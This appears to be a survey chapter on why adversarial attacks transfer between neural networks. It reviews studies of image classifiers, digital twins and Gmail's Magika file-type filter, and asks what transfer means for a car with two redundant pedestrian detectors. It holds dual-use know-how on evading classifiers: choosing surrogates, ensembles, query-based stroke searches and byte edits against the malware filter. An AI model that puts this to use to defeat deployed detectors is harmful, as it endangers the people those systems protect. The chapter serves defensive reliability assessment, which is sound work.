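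This attack is much larger than it needs to be to fool the first model, which takes a change of just over 0.0015 per input. Fooling the second model takes just over 0.015, and this ratio of ten is the inverse of the cosine. Between those two sizes the attack fools only the first model, so the transfer rate for this picture jumps from 0 to 100% as the change per input passes 0.015.

Now suppose that each input instead moves up or down by 0.02 at random. Most of the changes cancel. The score shifts by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 × √1,000, or about 0.63, so a fall of 1.5 is rare. In a million random changes, each model misses the pedestrian about 8,900 times and both miss together about 150 times, compared with about 80 if their misses were fully independent. This gives a β near 1.7%.

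Testing this pair with random noise would give a β well inside the range that the IEC checklist allows for logic systems. But with adversarial perturbations of the same size, every attack that defeats the first model also defeats the second.

The gap widens with the number of inputs, because the effect of an aimed change grows in proportion to that number, while the effect of a random change grows only with its square root. For an image made up of 150,000 numbers, an alignment of 0.01 gives a transferred attack nearly four times the typical effect of random noise of the same size. Attacks can therefore transfer between networks whose gradients look almost unrelated.

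### The first reports

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced adversarial examples for deep networks and also reported that they transfer. In one experiment, the researchers split MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks of the same design on each half. They then searched for the smallest changes that fooled the first network. These changes fooled the second network 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. When the researchers enlarged the changes by roughly two thirds, the second network failed on 43% of the images, while noise of that strength caused errors on 2.7%. In the linear example, too, the smallest successful attack fools only the first model, but a larger one also fools the second.

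Szegedy and colleagues did not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. They suggested that these examples might be extremely improbable points spread densely among ordinary pictures, as the rational numbers are among the reals.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples don't lie in tiny pockets of input space, because nothing would make two networks have pockets in the same places. They attributed the vulnerability to networks responding almost linearly to their inputs, so that many tiny changes to an input add up to a large change in the output. An attacker therefore doesn't have to hit a precise point. Any direction that increases the loss will work if the attacker goes far enough along it, and there are many such directions.

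Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks make the same mistakes because they all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training data. They built adversarial digits against a deep network and gave them to two shallow models, one linear and one made of units that respond only near a learned reference point. When the deep network and the linear model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the other shallow model. This difference fits the hypothesis, but Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that the hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

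Researchers trained twelve networks that differed only in their random starting weights and other chance elements of training, and averaged the outputs. Attacks built against one of the twelve gave the group an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for attacks built against the whole group, so the attacker gained little from knowing the other eleven.

### Shared directions and nearby borders

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted the mutually perpendicular directions that each fool a network on a given picture. If an attack needs only a fraction α of the effect of moving the same distance along the gradient, there can be up to 1/α² such directions. In the 1,000-input example, the full effect is 20 and the margin is 1.5, so α is 0.075 and the first model has 177 of them.

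For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found about 44 directions per picture that fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of these also fooled the target. A random change within the space these directions span fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. Because each network can be fooled along so many dimensions, the sets of attacks that succeed against them are likely to overlap.

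The often-quoted figure of 25 applies only to that one pair. Between two convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, only about two of the surrogate's 15 adversarial directions transferred. Random changes within the spanned space still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

The group also measured the distance between the class borders of a logistic classifier, a support vector machine (another simple classifier) and a neural network. For most pairs, the gap between the two models' borders was smaller than the distance from the picture to the border, whether measured in the direction of an attack, towards a real picture of another class or in a random direction. An attack that slightly overshoots the first border therefore crosses the second as well.

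One attack in the same study used no surrogate. It shifted each picture of a 3 or a 7 slightly in the direction from the average picture of its own digit to the average picture of the other. Accuracy fell from above 98% to between 39% and 76% on four kinds of model, and the digits stayed legible. In this simple task, the data alone were enough to attack models that the attacker had never seen.

Close decision boundaries help explain transfer, but they leave open why separately trained models draw them in nearly the same place. Tramèr and colleagues showed that models do not have to. They altered two pixels in the centre of each image of a 3 or a 7, giving the pixels opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A linear model cannot use this clue because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic model can because it multiplies pixels together. Both models remained easy to attack,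 but attacks on one did not work on the other. Adding the two changes together fooled both. Redundant channels can therefore have a low transfer rate and still both fail on a single altered input.

### Predictive but fragile features in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) traces the shared borders to the training data. The paper defines a *feature* as any function that turns a picture into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. Networks are trained only for accuracy, so they also learn features that are useful but fragile. Two networks trained on the same task are likely to learn many of the same fragile features, so an attack that reverses those features works on both.

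Their main experiment was designed to isolate the fragile patterns. They started with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then used that class as its label. A picture that people would still clearly see as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when the wrong classes were random and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule, such as always relabelling dogs as cats. Guessing would get 10%, and ordinary training gets 95.3%.

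Since only the tiny alterations connected the pictures with their labels, the alterations must contain patterns that also occur in real cats. The lower figure, from the fixed rule, is the stronger evidence because visible shapes there point to the wrong answer. A network that learned from them would do worse than chance on real photographs. With random labels, faint traces of visible shape could help a little, as Gabriel Goh found.

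In a second test, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on mislabelled pictures built with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Attacks built on ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures. The hypothesis predicts this result, though five architectures are thin evidence.

This explanation does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues describe work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed examples that do not transfer and from which a network cannot learn to classify real pictures. Some attacks therefore exploit peculiarities of one network. These attacks matter less for redundant channels, because a second channel can catch a failure that affects only one network.

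### Similar features inside different networks

Two networks that learn the same patterns from their data might represent them in similar ways, even with very different weights. Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of convolutional networks on MNIST and varied the distance between their weights. This distance did not affect how well adversarial examples transferred. The two networks' activations in a late layer had a correlation of about 0.975, meaning that one network's features were almost a rescaled and rotated copy of the other's.

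They then added a term to the training objective that penalised this correlation, and transfer fell considerably, though less so for large perturbations. Reducing the supposed cause reduced the effect, which is stronger evidence of a causal link than observing the two together. However, the strong correlation they reported was between networks of identical architecture on an easy task.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) explains transfer using two networks that compute exactly the same function but store the intermediate results in different coordinates. Every attack on the input transfers, because the two networks give identical outputs for every input. An attack that alters the intermediate numbers directly usually fails on the second network, because the same numbers represent something else there. An altered street scene is an attack on the input, so different internal coordinates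 don't protect the car.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, reached a different result with larger networks and varied architectures. They altered one photograph until a ResNet-50 produced nearly the same features for it as for an unrelated photograph, then measured how similar the two photographs' features were in other networks. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.33 in VGG16, another convolutional network, and 0.07 in ViT, a transformer that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Ordinary networks seem to share few features, and attacks may transfer between them through a small number of very vulnerable ones.

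Similarity rose in all twelve networks tested when the ResNet-50 had undergone mild adversarial training, which made it resist very small perturbations. It reached 0.53 in VGG16 and about 0.2 in ViT. When the ResNet-50 had undergone strong adversarial training, similarity fell to 0.33 and 0.09. Springer and colleagues conclude that slightly robust networks rely on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network. They suspect that very robust networks ignore the fragile patterns that ordinary networks use, so attacks built against very robust networks don't alter those patterns.

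The rise and fall of the scores within each network is better evidence than their absolute levels. CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions, already scored 0.53 with the ordinary surrogate, probably because it gives even unrelated photographs fairly similar representations. Another limitation is that all the surrogates were versions of a single architecture.

Awad and colleagues saw a related difference when they mapped which parts of a picture influenced each network's decision. In their examples, an ordinary network relied on small local areas, while its adversarially trained counterpart used more general features of the object. They argue that attacks on those general features work against many targets, whereas attacks built against ordinary networks transfer mainly to close relatives, such as a larger version of the same design. The maps illustrate this idea, but there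 are too few of them to establish it.

The high correlation that Wiedeman and Wang found is compatible with the low overlap that Springer and colleagues found. Two networks of the same design, trained on simple digits, can differ only slightly. A convolutional network and a transformer trained on a thousand kinds of object can differ much more, but they still have enough in common for an attacker with a suitable surrogate to fool both.

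### Features packed into too few dimensions

More recent proposed explanations involve how networks store what they learn. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, but a network may need to represent thousands of features. Networks tend to handle this through *superposition*, in which each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. This works on ordinary pictures because only a few features are active at once.

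Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe the cost. If feature i has activation $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ of length one, the network's reading of feature j is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The network's reading for any one feature includes interference from all the other active features. An attacker can activate many unrelated features in a combination that never occurs in real pictures, so that their combined interference changes the reading. For example, using invented figures, if 40 features each overlap with "pedestrian" by −0.05 and the attacker raises each by 0.5, the reading for "pedestrian" falls by 1, although no single feature has changed much. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses the same mechanism to explain why adversarial changes look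 like noise to a person.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial networks in which they could control the overlap between features. The attacks found by a standard search closely matched the directions predicted from the geometry, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% as their arrangements of features became more alike. The arrangement depends on which features often occur together in the training data, so networks trained on similar data develop similar interference and weak points.

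The superposition explanation adds a mechanism that the fragile-features account lacks, and it leads to a measurable prediction. The striking transfer figures come from the artificial networks, though. For vision transformers trained on real photographs, the study confirmed that attacks had the predicted structure. It treats superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, so there may be other causes.

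### What the explanations imply for a change of architecture

The car maker with two detectors chose different architectures so that they would fail on different pictures. How much this helps depends on what makes networks similar.

| If transfer comes from | then a different architecture |
|---|---|
| Near-linear responses to the input | helps only if the new design is much less linear, and such designs have been hard to train |
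| Borders that lie close together | helps if it moves the border by more than the attacker can overshoot |
| Fragile patterns in the training data | helps little, unless it is worse at picking up those patterns |
| The same features in different coordinates | does not help while the features stay correlated |
| A small overlap between ordinary networks | helps against an ordinary surrogate, and less against a slightly robust one |
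| Interference between packed features | helps only if it changes how the features are arranged, which depends largely on the data |

Most of these explanations attribute the main coupling factor to the task and the data, and good evidence supports this. Attacks transfer between models as different as a linear classifier and a neural network, and the shift between average digits can be computed without a trained model. Two detectors from different suppliers would share this coupling factor if they learned from similar street scenes.

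Architecture still affects how well an attack transfers. Among the five architectures Ilyas and colleagues tested, those that learned the fragile patterns less readily were also fooled less. According to *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025), two earlier groups found that attacks on related architectures produce similar perturbations.

The kind of similarity that matters most for transfer can change with the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that, among detectors for faked images, transfer under one attack method depended more on a shared backbone, the main body of the network, while transfer under another depended more on shared pretraining and training data. The study did not measure gradients or internal features, so any explanation of this difference is an interpretation. For an assessor, this means that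 no single degree of similarity between two networks holds for every attack.

Low transfer in a test may reflect a poorly matched surrogate and reveal little about the target. The ViT that shared so little with an ordinary ResNet-50 shared about three times as much with a slightly robust one. Two detectors can even have perpendicular gradients, so that a small attack on either leaves the other unharmed. A third network whose gradient lies halfway between theirs would still have a cosine of 0.71 with both. An assessor who tests the two detectors only against each other would not discover that an attack built on the third network could affect both.

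## How often attacks transfer between different architectures

Published transfer rates vary so much that a single figure is of little use without the conditions under which it was measured. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, attacked 17 image classifiers without access to their weights, using the same four surrogate models and the same perturbation budget of 8 levels out of 255 throughout. The average success rate on transformers was 20% with the simplest attack method and 78% with the best, so either figure reflects the attack method at least as much as the networks.

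### What a transfer rate counts

Researchers do not always report T, and often use a different fraction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team alters 1,000 pictures. The surrogate misreads 900 of them. The target misreads 500, including 200 that it misread before anyone altered them, and 480 pictures fool both networks. The same experiment then gives four results:

- T, which counts only the pictures that fool the surrogate, is 480 out of 900, or 53%.
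- The target's error rate under attack is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%.
- The share of pictures that the target used to read correctly and now misreads is 300 out of 800, or 37.5%.
- J, the joint attack success for two channels that use these networks, is 480 out of 1,000, or 48%.

An inaccurate target model raises the first, second and fourth figures even if the attack has no effect, so a report of any of them must include the model's accuracy without an attack.

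Researchers also differ on what counts as fooling the target. Zou and colleagues sent altered pictures to the image-recognition services of Google, Alibaba and Baidu, 100 for each attack method. Their best attack succeeded on 55%, 53% and 64% of the pictures, respectively, when success meant that the correct label was missing from the service's five most likely answers, and on 60%, 56% and 68% when it meant only that the first answer was wrong. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) counts any change in the target's answer, which would include a wrong answer that becomes right.

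### What moves the rate

A larger budget makes transfer more likely, though in real networks the rise is more gradual than the jump in the linear example. Most recent experiments on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, use a budget of 8 or 16 levels, where the effect is already large.

The kind of change an attacker may make also matters. Gupta and colleagues paint thin coloured strokes over only about 2% of a picture. These strokes fooled a ResNet-50 on every test picture, even though it had been adversarially trained against changes of up to 4 levels per pixel. A network that resists faint noise can still be easy to fool with a few strokes, which are closer to what someone at a roadside could produce.

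Attacks, whether direct or transferred, succeed much less often when they aim for one particular wrong answer. With up to 10,000 queries, the strokes made a ResNet-50 give some wrong answer on 98.4% of pictures and a particular wrong answer chosen at random on 43%. The untargeted figure is the relevant one for the pedestrian detectors.

The attack method and the choice of surrogates can matter more than the budget. Zou and colleagues used two small transformers and two convolutional networks as surrogates. The table shows average attack success on nine other transformers and eight other convolutional networks. Each row adds one refinement.

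| Attack method | Transformers | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated small steps against the average of the surrogates | 20.3% | 27.6% |
| The same, carrying over part of the direction of earlier steps | 39.3% | 46.3% |
| The same, with random changes to the picture's size at each step | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The same, combining gradients from the areas each surrogate attends to and the areas it ignores | 77.5% | 83.7% |

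The first and last rows have the same targets and budget. A low transfer rate in a test may therefore mean only that the testers used a basic attack. The target also matters, since the best method succeeded on 54% of pictures with one transformer, Swin-B, and on 89% with another, TNT-S.

An attacker who can send pictures to the target and read its scores does not need transfer, so transfer rates describe the risk from attackers without that access. The method of Gupta and colleagues adds strokes one at a time, keeps those that most reduce the network's confidence, and then tries to replace each with a better one. Within 10,000 queries it fooled the ResNet-50 on 98.4% of pictures and the transformer ViT-B/16 on 95.2%. Someone who buys the same model of car and gains access to the detector's scores could run such a search on that car and use the result against every car with the same weights.

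### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Awad and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of architectures. They prepared 36 designs from the main convolutional and transformer families, each in two versions, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Testing all 72 networks against one another would have taken too much computation, so they chose eight surrogates and sixteen targets. The surrogates were small networks of four designs (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny), and the targets were larger networks of eight designs, with both versions of each design included.

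The test used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each category. The attack, MIG, could change each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255 and could not query the target models. It averages gradients over 20 copies of the picture, ranging from almost black to full brightness. This helps it find the pixels that matter most to the model's decision, and it transfers between convolutional networks and transformers better than the standard gradient attack. The table gives the average accuracy of the target models, so a lower number means more attacks transferred.

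| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Ordinary targets lose 58% of their correct answers to attacks from ordinary surrogates, while adversarially trained targets lose only 25%. With adversarially trained surrogates, the losses rise to 66% for ordinary targets and 80% for adversarially trained ones. Testers who used only ordinary surrogates would have concluded that adversarial training blocks most transferred attacks.

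Since the attacker chooses the surrogate, a defender should plan for the bottom row. There, the adversarially trained targets do worse than the ordinary ones, by more than their lower starting accuracy explains. A car maker that adversarially trained both detectors, even with good reason in each case, would add a new coupling factor between them.

Awad and colleagues trained their networks to resist changes of up to 2 levels but attacked them with changes of up to 16. The adversarially trained DenseNet121 got 63.5% of ordinary pictures right. Under direct attack this fell to 33.3% at a budget of 2 and 8.1% at a budget of 5, so it had almost no resistance left at 16. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker with a larger budget gains a lot from a slightly robust surrogate, but not that adversarial training is harmful within the budget it was meant for. Awad and colleagues did not vary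 the strength of the training, so their figures may not hold for very robust surrogates, which Springer and colleagues found to share less with ordinary networks than slightly robust ones do.

### Between convolutional networks and transformers

The car's two detectors might differ as much as a convolutional network and a transformer do. The target accuracy for each combination is the average over the individual pairs that Awad and colleagues tested.

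| Surrogate and target | Both adversarially trained | Adversarially trained surrogate, ordinary target | Ordinary surrogate, adversarially trained target | Both ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 9.0% | 22.2% | 46.7% | 27.3% |
| Convolutional to transformer | 19.3% | 34.7% | 54.9% | 52.4% |
| Transformer to convolutional | 23.8% | 34.3% | 49.4% | 41.1% |
| Transformer to transformer | 6.9% | 39.5% | 48.3% | 33.9% |

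Attacks were less effective between architecture families than within them in almost every column of the results. When surrogates and targets both had ordinary training, attacks from convolutional networks reduced the transformer's accuracy from 83.8% to 52.4%, a loss of a little over a third of its correct answers. Convolutional targets lost about two thirds. When the surrogates were adversarially trained, the transformer lost 59% of its correct answers, and belonging to a different family protected it much less.

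The transformer rows rest on little evidence because they cover only one transformer design, with a small version as the surrogate and a larger one as the target. Each figure in the last row comes from a single pair of networks. For the pair with adversarial training on both sides, Awad and colleagues give 11.95% in their text and 6.90% in their full results. Only the 6.90% figure fits their overall average of 13.16%.

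Within an architecture family, however, attacks from ordinary surrogates transfer better. Attacks crafted on an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.5% accuracy, while those crafted on an adversarially trained DenseNet121 reduced it only to 12.0%. An attacker who knows the target's architecture does best with an ordinary, smaller model from the same family, and one who does not know it does better with a robust surrogate.

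Names are a poor guide to which networks are related. The lowest accuracy for any ordinary target was 5.4%, for MobileNetV3 attacked with adversarial examples made on EfficientNet-B0. Awad and colleagues explain that MobileNetV3 uses elements of EfficientNet. An assessor who saw the two names on a parts list would probably record them as different architectures.

Because every target received the same altered pictures, these results also give a lower bound on how often the networks failed together. With the adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 as surrogate, the ordinary DenseNet201 classified 10.1% of the pictures correctly and the ordinary ViT-B/16 classified 29.7% correctly. Even if they never classified the same picture correctly, the two networks must have failed together on at least 60% of the pictures. Without an attack, they could have failed together on at most 16%. DenseNet201 is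 convolutional and ViT-B/16 is a transformer, and the attacker had the weights of neither.

The gap between families also appears with other kinds of attack. Gupta and colleagues designed strokes to fool one network and tested them on others. Transfer was moderate between related convolutional networks and lower between convolutional networks and transformers. One reason may be that the two families rely on different parts of a picture. When Zou and colleagues put random noise over the areas that mattered most to a ResNet-18, the accuracy of other convolutional networks fell by up to 30% and that of transformers by no more than 10%. The last row of their attack table shows results for a method that exploits this difference by altering both sets of areas in the same picture.

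### Whether similarity between networks predicts transfer

An assessor cannot run every attack on every pair of networks, so a similarity score that predicted transfer would be useful. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) tested one of the most popular similarity scores, centred kernel alignment (CKA). To calculate it for two layers, one feeds both networks the same pictures and records how similar each layer's outputs are for every pair of pictures. CKA measures how well the two patterns of similarity agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The layers can differ in size, so CKA is suitable for comparing architectures.

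Klause and Bunzel compared 20 convolutional networks. The similarity between two networks, averaged over all layers, had a mean of 0.45. The least similar pair was VGG11 and DenseNet201 (0.32), and the most similar was SqueezeNet and MNASNet (0.57), both small networks for mobile devices. The first layers were the most alike, probably because every network starts by detecting edges and textures. Klause and Bunzel then built adversarial examples with various attack methods, tested them on the other networks, and checked whether similarity was related to attack success.

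Klause and Bunzel found no consistent relationship between how similar two networks are and how often attacks transfer between them. Four measures of correlation suggested a trend for some smaller networks and for the DenseNets, but none for the ResNets and RegNets. No attack method's transfer rate correlated with similarity across all the networks. SqueezeNet and MNASNet were the most similar pair, yet the transfer rate between them was one of SqueezeNet's lowest. A second similarity score, designed to compare only layers at about the same depth, gave a wider range of values, from 0.40 to 0.75, but predicted transfer no better.

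In an apparent exception, Klause and Bunzel trained a decision tree, a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict attack success rates from the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. For attacks that work only through queries, 74% of its predictions for untargeted attacks and 96% for targeted ones were within one percentage point of the measured success rate.

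The tree's result is weaker than it sounds, because the success of these attacks hardly varied, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The layer counts may also have identified individual networks, letting the tree reproduce their usual rates, since each network appeared in many pairs and the researchers split the pairs at random between training and testing. An assessor would need a prediction for the white-box attacks, which use the network's own gradients, because their success varied most from one target to another. For these attacks, the tree's squared error was 15% to 34% larger than if it had always guessed the average.

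Klause and Bunzel's success rates may not be reliable. Direct attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average, but several kinds of transferred attack succeeded 92% to 94% of the time, and an attack should not work better on a network it was not built for. One of these was the Boundary Attack, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, yet Szegedy and colleagues found that such minimal changes rarely transfer. Targeted attacks also transferred more often than untargeted ones, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. The way Klause and Bunzel counted successes probably explains part of this, and if so, a weak relation between transfer and similarity could be hidden in their data.

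Their results on network size agree better with other work. Attacks built on small, simple networks such as AlexNet tended to transfer best, and Demontis and colleagues had already found that simpler surrogates work better. Large networks were the easiest targets, with transferred attacks succeeding on average 87% of the time against the largest RegNet and 68% against SqueezeNet.

Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, attack networks with a 3 × 3 image filter, similar to the ones that photo software uses to sharpen edges. They tune the filter's nine numbers until the filtered pictures fool a network. Depending on the network, the filter changed between 30% and 80% of predictions according to the paper's abstract, and between 45% and 94% according to its introduction. It transferred well among the three convolutional networks in the test. Warnecke and Rieck suggest that nine numbers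 can hardly capture the peculiarities of one network, so the filter has to exploit something that the networks share.

### Low transfer in models of a heat exchanger

The lowest transfer rates between architectures come from *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026), which studied neural networks that stand in for slow physical simulations. The networks predict the pressure and flow at 3,977 points inside a heat exchanger of the kind proposed for advanced nuclear reactors. They take 102 numbers as input, which are the inlet speed, the inlet temperature and the heat entering at 100 points along the wall. The study compared four architectures, all with average errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on normal data.

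Roy and colleagues tested attacks on four architectures, S-DeepONet, POD-DeepONet, MIMONet and NOMAD. The attacker can replace a few of the 102 inputs, for example by corrupting a sensor reading, as long as each new value stays within one standard deviation of that input's average. An attack succeeds if it changes the predicted field by more than 30%. The researchers tried each successful single-input attack on the other three architectures.

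| Attack built against | Success on the other architectures |
|---|---|
| S-DeepONet | 2% to 6% |
| POD-DeepONet | 6% to 12% |
| MIMONet and NOMAD | 9% to 36% |

Roy and colleagues think this happens because each design is most sensitive to different inputs. S-DeepONet reads the 100 heat values in sequence, so the last few affect its output unusually strongly. A change at that end of the wall exploits S-DeepONet in particular. They conclude that combining several architectures would give natural protection.

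The data support this for the attacks tested, but 30% is a high threshold for a change to one input. Even direct attacks on a single input met it in only 9% to 25% of test cases, depending on the network, so a transfer rate of 6% should be compared with those figures, not with 100%. At a 10% threshold, direct single-input attacks succeeded in 87% to 100% of cases, and transfer rates might be quite different.

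The other reservation is that the attacker optimised each attack against one network and did not try to make it transfer. Zou and colleagues nearly quadrupled the success rate against transformers by improving the method alone. A fair test of the proposed protection would search for one change to the input that moves the predictions of all four models. The heat exchanger is also only one benchmark. Still, its input is 102 numbers with physical meanings and tight limits, which gives an attacker far less room than the 150,000 numbers in a picture, so transfer may really be lower in systems of this kind.

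### A malware filter with a public twin

In one case, both the attack and the defence involved a working product, Gmail. Gmail has to decide which of several specialised malware scanners should examine each attachment. A small neural network called Magika helps by identifying the file type from 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of the file. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the file may never reach the PDF scanner. Google had published Magika's code and weights, and Gmail used the same weights.

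Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, used Magika's public weights to choose which bytes to change. Changing 13 bytes, in places where the file format allows it, fooled Magika in 90% of cases. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF between two of their own accounts.

The researchers then asked how much Google would gain by keeping a different network private. This resembles a two-channel system, since the attacker has one network and wants to fool another that does the same job. The researchers first retrained the same architecture from a new random starting point. Attacks that changed ten bytes worked on the retrained network 35% of the time, a large drop given that this network differed from the public one only by chance.

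Changing the architecture as well reduced transfer further when the attacker had only the public network. But an attacker can train substitute networks, so in effect the different architecture made the attack take more work. Nasr and colleagues varied the depth, filter size and layer width of their own copies and searched for changes that fooled all the copies at once. Success rose with the number and variety of copies, though they note that even this could not guarantee evasion against a defender with large resources.

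When the private network also read a slightly different selection of bytes from each file, transfer fell again. The attack's success rate passed 90% once the attacker trained up to 4,096 copies with different selections. An attacker who sent probe files to learn which bytes the private network was reading needed less computation.

The defense that held up best scrambles each 16-byte block of a file with one round of an encryption algorithm, using a secret key, before the private network classifies the file. Even an attacker with 512 substitute networks, each trained with a different key, needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google adopted this version. It is unclear whether the defense would work for images, because Nasr and colleagues suspect that it depends on file types having very distinct patterns, and more rounds of encryption noticeably reduced accuracy even on files.

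### From image files to real streets

All the transfer rates so far come from attacks fed to the network as exact pixel values. A printed pattern must first be captured by a camera, which weakens many attacks even when the architecture stays the same. Gupta and colleagues photographed their altered pictures with a phone from a fixed distance of 20 centimetres, without tilt, which are mild conditions compared with a street. When they gave the photographs to a ResNet-50, their attack's success rate fell from 99% to 46%, and that of a rival attack using irregular patches fell from 85% to 52%.

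In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested physical attacks from the academic literature on the sign recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they did not generalise to the other systems, and overall success was much lower than laboratory results had suggested.

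One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly keep a recognised sign in memory until the car has driven past it. To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to prevent recognition during the whole approach, because a single correct reading defeats the attack. A pattern that fools the network in nine out of ten camera frames therefore fails on the road, even though it does well in laboratory tests. The same memory helps the opposite attack, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there.

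A pedestrian detector that tracks people from frame to frame would get some of this protection, although it has less time than a sign reader and the person may be moving. The protection comes from how the car uses its network's outputs, not from the network's architecture. The study is therefore good evidence that laboratory transfer rates overstate the danger to current cars, but weak evidence that using different architectures prevents attacks from transferring.

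### When transfer is high, moderate or low

The table sorts the main results by the share of attacks that transferred. For Awad and colleagues, the percentage is the share of the target's correct answers that the attack removed.

| Transfer | Conditions | Measured example |
|---|---|---|
| High (more than half) | The surrogate is a smaller relative of the target | 89%, DenseNet121 to DenseNet201 (Awad and colleagues) |
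| | The surrogate had mild adversarial training and the budget is large | 59% to 80%, across and within families (Awad and colleagues) |
| | Several surrogates from both families and a refined method | 78% to 84% (Zou and colleagues) |
| Moderate (a fifth to a half) | One ordinary convolutional surrogate and a transformer target | 37% (Awad and colleagues) |
| | An ordinary surrogate and an adversarially trained target | 25% (Awad and colleagues) |
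| | The same design retrained, with few bytes changed | 35% (Nasr and colleagues) |
| Low (about a fifth or less) | A basic method at a moderate budget, transformer targets | 20% (Zou and colleagues) |
| | An attack on one input that exploits a peculiarity of one design | 2% to 6% (Roy and colleagues) |
| | A target that scrambles its input with a secret key | 20%, with many bytes changed (Nasr and colleagues) |

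Most of the conditions for low or moderate transfer depend on the attacker, who can easily replace a basic method or a poor surrogate with a better one. The car maker controls whether the two detectors come from different families, but that choice helps less as the attacker improves. In the experiments of Awad and colleagues, a transformer lost 27 percentage points less accuracy than convolutional targets when the convolutional surrogates were ordinary, and 13 points less when they were adversarially trained. In the experiments of Zou and colleagues, whose surrogates came from both families, the gap in average attack success was 6 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different budgets and networks, but an assessor who relied on the 27-point figure would be assuming that the attacker had chosen a poor surrogate.

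## Joint failure on ordinary inputs and under attack

The chance that both of the car's detectors miss the same pedestrian depends on whether an attacker chooses the images. In ordinary driving, traffic, weather and light determine them, and reliability engineers have had a formula for joint failure under such conditions since the 1980s.

### Why separate development does not make failures independent

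Eckhardt and Lee published the first version of the formula in 1985, for programs that separate teams write from one specification. Their key idea was that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program fails on input x. If we train the same neural network design many times from different random starting weights, θ(x) is the share of the resulting networks that misread picture x. It might be almost zero for a person in daylight and 0.1 for a person in dark clothes at night.

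Let P(x) be the chance that ordinary driving produces picture x. A network's average miss rate p is the sum of P(x)θ(x) over all pictures. Now suppose that two networks, A and B, come from training runs that have nothing to do with each other. For any one picture, whether A fails has no bearing on whether B fails, so both fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over all pictures gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \sum_x P(x)\,\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

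The second step uses the definition of covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. An engineer who tests each network separately and multiplies the results gets p_A p_B. The covariance is positive if pictures that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B.

Eckhardt and Lee considered two versions from the same process, so the covariance equals the variance of θ, which is positive unless every picture is equally hard. Two networks trained by the same recipe therefore fail together more often than the product of their individual failure rates would suggest, even if the teams that train them have no contact.

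Suppose that one demand in 100 involves a hard picture, and that each network independently misses the pedestrian in one in ten of those and in none of the others. Each network then misses one pedestrian in 1,000 demands, as in the earlier examples. Both miss on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of demands, or 100 in a million, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent across all demands. β is therefore 10%, entirely because some pictures are harder than others.

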